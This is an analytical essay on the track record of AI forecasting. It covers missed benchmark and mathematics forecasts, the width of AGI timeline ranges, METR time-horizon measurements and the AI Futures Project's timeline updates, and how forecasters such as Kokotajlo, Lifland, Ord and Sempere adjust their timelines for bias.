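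Few people did better. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who in July 2025 predicted rapid progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". Todd says his own forecast was wrong partly because he expected new ideas to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so the Millennium result wasn't a fluke.

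That miss is still the most striking, but the AI Impacts surveys cover dozens of milestones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged that researchers had got the overall pace "just right". That judgement came before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, but it is a good reason not to assume AI researchers' forecasts have always been too late. They seem to have been most wrong about mathematics.

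### People who expected faster progress

Some leaders of AI companies have predicted advances that didn't arrive on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts three such predictions as misses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, and only five of its 11 had been settled by September 2026, so its list can't show how often leaders are wrong.

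Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly early, and that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. An error of that size matters a lot when planning next year's budget, but hardly at all when judging whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. It is also much smaller than the AI researchers' error about mathematics.

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to score because its writers included many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that by early 2026 measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months. The estimate varied with the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July 2026 new data had raised their overall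 figure to about 75%. Progress was still slower than in the scenario, as one would expect, because its writers had built it around their most likely dates, which were earlier than their medians. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, scored her own predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January she had chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. If those odds were right, AI should do about five of the ten. By 13 August it had clearly finished *Pokémon* and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably made a simple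 computer game. It had also proved results good enough for a top mathematics journal, though perhaps without being able to write the paper, but it was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of tasks completed depends on whether the mathematics paper counts. About 60% of the forecast period had passed, so AI would have been exactly on schedule with three tasks, excluding the paper, and about a third ahead with four, including it. In January, several people whose views she respects had told her that her predictions were probably too optimistic.

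### AI models that forecast science

AI models also tend to predict that scientific advances will come later than they do. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,760 advances from eight fields, all of which became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Six models read descriptions of some of these advances and predicted when each would appear. The table covers events after each model's training data ended.

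| Model | Training data ends | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | 4 months late |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 6.5 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 10 months late |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 12 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 13 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 26 months late |

In one example, Wu and colleagues described a finding about opioid painkillers in mice. GPT-5.4 called it "a fairly specific pharmacological breakthrough" and predicted it would appear in November 2029. The result had appeared in December 2025.

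Wu and colleagues tested the models only on events that had already happened, which exaggerates this lateness. Suppose a model predicts that each of 100 possible advances will take two years, and that is the correct average. Twenty of them happen within the first year. If researchers test the model then, on only those twenty, every prediction will look more than a year too late. Archives of old predictions have the opposite problem, because dates that have passed without the predicted event are always too early. The clearest case is GPT-5.4, whose training data ended only seven months before the last events. Its predicted dates could be at most seven months too early but many years too late.

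Other parts of the study have less of this problem. Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same background information on 100 advances in AI, and the people estimated the dates more accurately. But the people answered after many of the events had happened, and some may have half-remembered them, although they were told to skip any they recognised. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues asked models when AI would reach 83% on a version of the OSWorld benchmark, when the best score was 79.6%. AI reached 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. This tested the models on a real future event, but with only one question.

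Specialised AI forecasters do much better than these models on general questions about world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. But good results on elections and prices might not carry over to AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists learning how well the skill transfers to less traditional questions as one of the main unsolved problems. Until someone tests this, people who ask a chatbot to check their AI timeline can't be sure it will correct a bias toward late dates.

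### One miss or many

The four missed AI forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament may amount to a single mistake, because better language models raised all the scores. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 3 in 100,000, too low for luck to be a plausible explanation. If the outcomes nearly always happened together, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. For the experts, the same calculation gives a range from 0.2% to 8.6%. These probabilities are still low, but forecasters who consider many technologies should sometimes see an outcome they thought had a 1 in 12 chance.

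AI Digest found that respondents who expected more on one measure mostly expected more on the others. A group that underestimates AI in general will therefore be wrong about most benchmarks at once, so adding benchmarks to the tournament provides little new evidence of how biased the group is.

The misses could also come from one unusually fast period. Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, during which AI improved faster than its earlier trend, although the exercises together cover a longer time.

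| Forecasts made | Forecasts for | Group | Benchmark forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to September 2021 | June 2022 | Hypermind | Far too low on MATH and MMLU |
| July 2022 | June 2023 | Metaculus | About right |
| June to October 2022 | 2024 and 2025 | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Too low |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | End of 2025 | AI Digest's readers | Mostly close, Cybench far too low |
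| August 2025 to May 2026 | End of 2026 | LEAP | Too low |

Faster progress since 2024 can't explain the errors of 2021 and 2022. The two groups whose forecasts came close had both just seen a large jump, Minerva in one case and o3 in the other. This suggests that forecasters underestimate how often such jumps happen, but do well for a while after one. That is a guess based on five exercises, but it fits the facts better than a constant bias toward late dates.

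The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so when scores are low, a forecast can be too low by much more than it can be too high. When the best MATH score was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Big misses on a new and difficult benchmark will therefore nearly always be underestimates, even if forecasters have no bias. Prieto avoided this problem by looking at percentiles instead of points, and still found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

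Critics also point out that organisers pick benchmarks on which AI is likely to improve, leaving out tests that AI solved years ago or that seem hopeless. This helps to explain why scores rose so fast, but not why forecasters were wrong, since they knew which benchmarks they were forecasting. Choosing benchmarks after the results are known is a more serious problem, and it affects articles about surprising progress more than tournaments. For example, people rarely mention that AI fell short of the forecast on one benchmark in Steinhardt's contest.

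### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Even if forecasters were proven to underestimate progress on benchmarks, that would be little evidence about whether their AGI dates are too late. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. Sarma and colleagues call how to use track records for long-range forecasts an open problem.

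AI Digest's survey provides a more direct comparison, because respondents gave both forecasts for 2025 and a date for machines that can do every cognitive task. Those who expected such machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others and were slightly less accurate overall, by an amount that could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains how two people can agree about benchmarks but disagree by decades about AGI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of about 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. A large part of their disagreement is about how well benchmark scores indicate an AI's ability to do real work.

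Cotra has a similar reservation about her own forecasts. She chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are easier for AI. She therefore doesn't think she should automatically raise her probability of much more extreme milestones, although nothing in 2026 has made her think they are less likely.

Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. AI's use at work grew a little faster than expected. Most of the panel predicted that people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Both figures are small, so forecasters could miss by that much and still be right that the economy as a whole would barely change. AI revenue of $100 billion a year was also far ahead of forecasts, but it equals about a third of 1% of American GDP.

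The same forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will pass tests and overestimate how much those tests matter. The first error makes an AGI date too late and the second makes it too early. But it is risky to assume that test scores are overrated. Todd and others thought good scores on difficult mathematics problems wouldn't soon lead to new discoveries, and they did. However, a mathematical proof is much easier to check than the work done in most jobs.

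Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as its experts did, on a ten-level scale from minor inventions to the rise of humans. By then the superforecasters' median AGI date was 2047, on the same condition as the experts' 2050. In 2022 superforecasters had been the more sceptical group on every AI question in the table, so anyone who still moves superforecasters' dates earlier to correct for that scepticism may be correcting an error they no longer make.

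## Are forecast ranges too narrow or too wide?

Most comparisons of AI forecasts with outcomes use only the median forecast, which can't show whether the range around it was wide enough. Forecasters' ranges for the arrival of AGI span several decades. Their ranges for AI progress over the next year are much narrower, and actual progress has exceeded the top of some of them.

### Published ranges for AGI

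In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, on either side of the median of 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists gives this overall forecast:

| By the end of | Chance of AGI, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
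| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The middle half of the conditional forecast covers 26 years. The middle half of the overall forecast covers about 49 years, from 2042 to 2091, if the chances rise steadily between the years in the table. Quoting the conditional quartiles without stating the condition therefore makes the experts sound about twice as sure of the date as they are. Both ranges also describe a typical expert's uncertainty and leave out disagreement among experts.

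Even forecasters known for predicting early dates had very wide ranges before November 2026. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. For superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, his 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195, and Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165.

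Nearly all of this width is on the late side. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile for expert-level AI was three years before his median, and his 90th was more than twenty years after it. Nobody can check the late end of such a range for decades. If superintelligence arrived in 2030, that date would fall inside both men's intervals, but this wouldn't show whether a 10% chance of arrival after 2195 had been reasonable.

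### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to test. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours. Growth at the average rate since 2019 would have led to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because growth might have sped up.

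Starting from five hours in January, her three figures correspond to doubling times of roughly seven, five and four months. The range therefore covered both METR's original estimate (seven months) and its newer one (131 days), but left little room for growth to speed up again.

In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. On 5 March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December, and she now guessed a horizon of over 100 hours. Her January percentiles fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale quite well, and that curve gave only about a 1% chance to a horizon above 100 hours, which she thought more likely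 than not seven weeks later.

By November her original forecast looked less bad. Citing METR's latest update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If this means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, AI had reached her 80th percentile with six weeks of the year left. Growth at the same pace would bring the horizon to about 52 hours by the end of December, only about half of her March guess. An outcome above the 80th percentile should happen one time in five, so this would be a poor reason to call her January range too narrow.

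METR's measurements are too imprecise to show whether forecast ranges are too narrow or too wide. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The equivalent 60% interval would span roughly a factor of three, slightly wider than Cotra's 60% range for a whole year of progress. A forecast of what METR will measure should have a wider range than a forecast of what AI will be able to do, because it also has to allow for measurement error.

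Estimates that go beyond METR's tasks are even less reliable. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated time horizons for Anthropic's Mythos model from an index of its other benchmark scores. His estimate at a 50% success rate was about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's suite took 30 hours. His estimate at an 80% success rate was about 6 hours, and METR later measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of the model. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November update that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

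### The speed-up at Anthropic

The AI Futures Project had a bigger surprise that month from a METR study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

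Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from these two figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then moved their dates much earlier. One of their milestones is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point where a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones. Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, giving a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Now everyone in the group thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.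 Kokotajlo's previous figure was 23%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

It isn't clear how badly the model failed, because nobody observed the 1.7 directly. METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, its contribution is about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

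The 4% figure was also the model's output, before any allowance for faults in the model. The new dates were well within Kokotajlo's old range, since he had given almost a one in four chance of expert-level AI by the end of 2027. A change of a year or two in his median is small compared with an 80% interval of more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project reported that his median for the Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. So the model's range for how much AI was already helping researchers was probably too narrow, but the episode is not evidence that Kokotajlo's range of dates was.

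*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why two members of the group had adjusted the width of their ranges in August, in opposite directions. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his date for the Automated Coder because three methods, extrapolating time horizons, programmers' productivity and company revenue, had given nearly the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs to all three. The group concedes that its members may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing inputs, although they tried not to look at the results first.

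Brendan Halstead thought the model "feels too confident", so he lowered its chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. This widened the forecast only toward later dates, and three months later the evidence led him to move his dates earlier. His change may still have been sensible given what he knew. But a forecaster who always widens the range toward later dates will be no better prepared for AI to arrive early.

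The group's new forecasts may have a similar problem with agreement between methods. Its simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Another method, which keeps only the old model's runs that match the 1.7 speed-up, gives February 2027. These dates are close, but several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own work. If those sources exaggerate how much AI is helping, the methods that rely on them will all give dates that are too early. The February 2027 date also comes only from runs to which the old model gave a very low probability, so it depends heavily on how well that model describes extreme cases.

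Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He points out that under exponential growth, small changes in acceleration can greatly change when a milestone arrives. This is a good reason to keep a fairly wide range even after strong evidence of fast progress.

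### Ord's case for broad timelines

In 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median is 2038 for AI that is doubling the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

Ord's main argument against narrow ranges is that well-informed people from many fields have given very different dates for years. Someone who gives a narrow range must think that most of these people are almost certainly wrong. But when two equally capable people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time.

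Ord also argues that the experts are less sure than their reputations suggest. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a lot. Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach.

Relying on a single date can also lead to bad plans. Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast for expert-level AI by American presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it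 would otherwise have.

One reader objected that Ord's milestone was too vague. He had described it as AI that could take over from humanity, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress, and these could happen at very different times. Ord accepted this but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. Some of the width in his forecast may come from the definition rather than from uncertainty about how fast AI will improve. Evidence about AI can't reduce that part, so a very wide range can make it hard to tell how much forecasters have learned.

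Other readers worried that broad timelines would draw attention away from early dates. One gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. This reader agreed that forecasts should be wide, but thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival because it is more dangerous and work done now can affect it more. Another doubted Ord's claim that people working on AI risk already prepare enough for early arrival, since hardly any of the research plans this reader had seen explained what would happen if AI came soon. These objections are about what to work on, so someone could accept both them and Ord's forecast. Ord himself wants governments to do more to prepare for early AI.

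Ord's argument from disagreement is weaker for people who can judge the evidence themselves, because experts may disagree for reasons a careful reader can check, such as whether one of them has seen recent results. Someone who bases a range mainly on other people's disagreement will also change it only after those people change their forecasts. Mowshowitz complains about something similar in the reaction to METR's report. He thinks many people should have moved their dates months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their internal work was going.

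### Where a wide range comes from

A fifty-year range can reflect real uncertainty if the forecaster has thought about the evidence and can't narrow it down. In that case, outcomes should be spread evenly over the forecaster's percentiles, with about 80% inside the 80% intervals.

Forecasters who hedge give a wider range than they believe. Someone who has publicly named a date has a reason to do this because, as Ord notes, most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. A hedger's 80% intervals might contain 95% of outcomes, with most of them near the middle. Some forecasters instead give a narrower range than they believe. The reader who gave a 50% chance within five years usually states probabilities close to what they would think without deferring to others, so that people don't end up copying each other. Their private range, which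 takes other people's views into account, is slightly wider.

Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree also widens the range. Whether it makes the range too wide depends on why they disagree. Suppose a chip delay and a software delay independently shift the date of a milestone, each by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. One forecaster knows only the chip delay, and the other knows only the software delay. Both give ranges of exactly the right width, so 80% of outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals. But if their two distributions are averaged, about 96% of outcomes fall inside the 80% intervals of the result. Averaging counts their disagreement as extra uncertainty, even though they disagree because each knows something the other doesn't.

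Averaging can help if the forecasters disagree because both are overconfident. Two people who give narrow ranges around 2030 and 2045 can't both be right, but the average allows for either date. People in laboratory experiments usually gave ranges that were too narrow, so this case may be more common. The table shows how to tell the cases apart, given enough forecasts.

| Why the range is wide | Outcomes inside its 80% intervals | Outcomes inside each individual's 80% intervals |
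|---|---|---|
| One person's real uncertainty | About 80% | About 80% |
| One person's hedging | More than 80% | More than 80% |
| Averaging people who know different things | More than 80% | About 80% |
| Averaging overconfident people | Can be close to 80% | Fewer than 80% |

The last two rows show why researchers should keep individual forecasts as well as the average. A researcher with only the average couldn't tell hedging from a mixture of good forecasts. The difference matters because hedgers should give narrower ranges, while people who know different things should share what they know and forecast again.

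### How many forecasts it would take

There are not yet enough AI forecasts with ranges to judge whether the ranges are too narrow or too wide. Todd checked five of his own. Three fell inside his intervals (AI's use at work, time horizons and revenue) and two missed (FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro). Two of the three successes are provisional, because they concern the end of 2026 and he was writing in October. He expected a time horizon of 6 hours at an 80% success rate, with a range of about 5 to 9 hours, and $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies.

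Todd doesn't state what confidence level he intended for his intervals, and this matters a lot. With perfectly sized 80% intervals, it would be unremarkable for three or fewer of five outcomes to fall inside. With perfectly sized 90% intervals, that would happen only about one time in twelve. With 50% intervals, he should expect slightly fewer than three outcomes to fall inside.

His two misses, both on benchmarks, probably had the same cause. Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent forecasts a set of related ones is worth:

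effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasts and ρ is the correlation between one forecast's success and another's. If ρ is 0.5, five forecasts count as about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred count as about 2. The effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so adding more benchmarks soon stops helping.

If 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes, it takes about 30 independent forecasts to have a good chance of detecting the problem. If they contain 70%, it takes about 110. Suppose that outcomes within a year have a correlation of 0.2, because AI as a whole did better or worse than expected, and that different years are independent. Ten forecasts a year then provide as much information as about 3.6 independent ones, so collecting the equivalent of 30 would take more than eight years. With fifty forecasts a year, it would still take about six and a half.

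A sample of forecasts that could settle the question would need to cover many years and subjects that don't all depend on the same advance. Forecasters would have to state in advance how confident they were in each range, and someone would have to score every forecast, including the unsurprising ones. Cotra and the AI Futures Project deserve credit for publicising their surprises, but people are more likely to write about a surprise than about a forecast that went as expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the best existing source, since it answers new questions every month on subjects from robotics to security. But its hundreds of members can't replace years of questions, because they all forecast the same outcomes.

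Forecasts of dates would be a closer test of AGI timelines than forecasts of scores. In spring 2026 the panel predicted when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May. If that doubled every 131 days, it would pass eight hours in November 2026, or in early 2027 if it doubled every seven months. A few dozen milestones like this, with a full range for each, could show whether forecasters' ranges for AI dates are the right width. Researchers would have to include milestones that AI hadn't yet reached, because counting only the others would overrepresent early arrivals.

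## How forecasters adjust their own timelines for bias

Too few forecasts have been scored to measure a particular forecaster's bias and subtract it. Forecasters who want to correct for bias have to guess how much to adjust, and several have publicly explained how they do it. Some list the biases toward earlier dates and those toward later dates, then compare the lists. Others run a model and adjust its date by hand, or apply a simple rule to someone else's prediction.

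### Comparing lists of reasons

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast with a median of 2050 for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, thought forecasts like this put the date too early, and gave three reasons. New technologies usually take decades to spread. People overestimate how general AI is, as researchers did in the 1950s and 1960s when they expected a program good at chess to soon be good at other things. Regulation would also slow AI down, as it had slowed nuclear power. Barnett thought these effects would add a few decades even to fairly optimistic forecasts, and he found it hard to see AI transforming the world within 50 years.

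Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that all three reasons pointed toward later dates, but he thought they added only about five years to a forecast. He said he could also list many reasons to move dates earlier, and that it was unclear which list was stronger. He added that the three reasons didn't imply a wait of 50 years, since Barnett could have made the same argument forty years earlier, and only ten years of that wait would have remained.

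Barnett replied that he had chosen reasons that were missing from existing forecasts. He had left out the general argument that the "outside view" (judging a case by the record of similar ones) points to late dates, because many people had already made it and forecasters had probably allowed for it. Checking whether forecasters have already allowed for an argument is a good way to decide whether to adjust a forecast, but it doesn't show how much to adjust it.

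Only one of the three reasons, the one about generality, is a bias. The other two, slow adoption and regulation, could delay AI's effects. Slow adoption matters only to someone forecasting those effects, so a person forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when the machines are feasible, should add nothing for it. Another participant accepted the points about adoption and regulation, rejected the one about generality, and added about five years to Cotra's dates. Nobody showed a calculation for five years or for a few decades. One reader complained that each side could go on naming biases forever, and that doing so had little to do with the truth.

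About two years later, Barnett said he had moved toward earlier dates because the pace of progress had surprised him and he had thought more about other questions. He still considered regulation underrated, but he no longer agreed with some of what he had written about generality.

### Should insiders discount their own dates?

In another discussion, someone argued that AI safety researchers should move their forecasts later because the field attracts people who expect AI soon. Kokotajlo accepted that this selection exists, and archives of old predictions provide some evidence for it. But he thought that most people outside the field are biased toward late dates because they don't want to sound like crackpots, like to come across as sober sceptics, or know little about the history of technology. He suspected that these biases were stronger overall, though not in every person.

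Kokotajlo guessed the direction of the net bias but didn't adjust his timelines for it. He said he prefers to settle important questions by reasoning from the evidence about AI itself, instead of guessing which biases are strongest and how much to correct for them. This way, he doesn't have to make up a number of years to adjust by. The approach helps less if the bias affects which evidence and arguments he comes across.

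The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), argued that bias in which arguments get discovered is a serious problem. His main target was very high estimates of the risk from AI, but much of his case applies to timelines too. Suppose there are 20 good arguments for early AI and 20 equally good ones for late AI. People who find the idea of early AI convincing spend years on it and discover 15 of the arguments for it. People who find it silly work on other things, and discover only four of the arguments for late AI. A newcomer who weighs all 19 known arguments perfectly fairly will still conclude that AI is coming early, because most of the arguments for late AI haven't been discovered.

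Sempere quotes a discussion in his forecasting group, Samotsvety, comparing the situation to Christian apologetics. Christianity has many more full-time defenders than full-time opponents, so the defenders have an answer ready for every common objection. The discussion also includes the counterexample that defenders of evolution had similar collections of answers and were right. So a one-sided debate doesn't show that the winning side is wrong, but it does make "our arguments beat theirs" weaker evidence than it seems to the winning side.

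Sempere had other reasons for doubt. He noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, which he put down to social pressure. He also expected unforeseen events, such as a pandemic or a war that disrupts supply chains, to mostly delay AGI. He gave about a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable to build by 2070.

He suggested that forecasters handle a model's output in three steps. They take the probability the model gives, estimate the chance that the model is roughly right, and then decide what they would believe if it were wrong. The overall probability is

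chance the model is right × model's probability + chance it is wrong × probability in that case

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2040. A forecaster who thinks the model is 60% likely to be right, and whose fallback estimate is 30%, ends up at 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. If the model had given 10%, the same forecaster would end up at 18%. The method pulls every forecast toward the fallback and makes dates later only when the fallback's date is later than the model's, so most of the argument about bias becomes an argument about which fallback to use.

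One reader doubted the claim that nobody looks for counterarguments, since academics win recognition by showing what AI systems can't do. The same reader thought selection also affects the people who fund AI safety work. Funders tend to be generalists, who may give too little weight to technical evidence and so expect advanced AI to arrive later than they should.

Sempere raised the most worrying problem himself. He wasn't sure, but he thought he might well have made it impossible for other people's object-level arguments to change his mind. Someone who treats every new argument for early AI as a product of selection won't be persuaded by any of them, even the good ones.

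One fair defense of object-level reasoning is that selection should distort measurements less than it distorts arguments, because METR's doubling time would be the same however many essays people wrote about it. But Sempere thinks selection also affects which evidence people hear about.

In 2021 Eli Lifland assumed that people who expected AGI early were more likely to be in AI safety, and his own median forecast for AGI was 2060. The AI Futures Project has published a history of his and Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecasts. Some of the early figures are reconstructions, and Kokotajlo's figure for November 2020 is for a "point of no return", not AGI.

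| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
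| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Between 2021 and January 2026, the gap between the two men's forecasts shrank from 31 years to about four, almost entirely because Lifland moved his date earlier. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022 after badly underestimating progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He thinks he moved it to 2035 in mid-2024 partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with earlier dates. Sempere worried about this kind of influence, though those people may also have had good evidence to share.

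Lifland's first five timeline revisions all went in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to go either way, this would happen about one time in sixteen. A forecaster who notices such a run has some reason to suspect a bias, based on their own record rather than a theory about their community. The evidence is weak, because one long stretch of fast progress could cause the whole run.

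### Moving a model's date by hand

The AI Futures Project publishes two forecasts for each milestone. One is the output of its model, and the other is what it calls an all-things-considered forecast. Its forecasters get from the first to the second roughly as follows:

1. They choose a range for each of the model's inputs and run the model many times.
2. They list what the model leaves out or may have got wrong.
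3. They guess how far these things should move the dates, and in which direction.
4. They move the median, widen or narrow the range, and publish the result beside the model's output.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains the adjustments that Lifland and Kokotajlo made that December. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

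Lifland added 18 months for model error only to the first milestone. For the second, AI that matches top experts at virtually every task, he moved the date about a year and a half earlier than the model's output. He thought the model's later stages were too slow because it ignores the possibility that AI will speed up the design and production of chips or automate the economy more broadly. His adjustments cut the gap between the two medians from more than five years to about two and a half.

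Kokotajlo considered a longer list of reasons to adjust his median but left it unchanged. His intuition was that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, and he had private information that suggested earlier dates. But he wanted to err toward caution, which for him meant later dates, and he expected progress to slow once AI companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) so quickly. He also compared the model with simpler methods. Extrapolating AI companies' revenue until it made up most of the world economy gave a date in the early 2030s. If time horizons grew at a steady exponential rate, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2034, or in 2030 at the faster recent rate.

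Kokotajlo didn't estimate how many years most of these considerations should shift his forecast. He widened his range in both directions, leaving about a 9% chance of AI taking off by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. This seems better than confidently shifting his median, since it's unknown how strong the considerations on either list are.

### An objection to adjusting by judgement

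The critic titotal had faulted the group's previous model, released with *AI 2027*, partly for relying on judgement where it could have used data. One version of that model required an estimate of when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and then adjusted the date by hand, but titotal thought they should have used the curve. More generally, titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or evidence behind it, and showed that many different curves fitted the same time horizons but led to very different dates.

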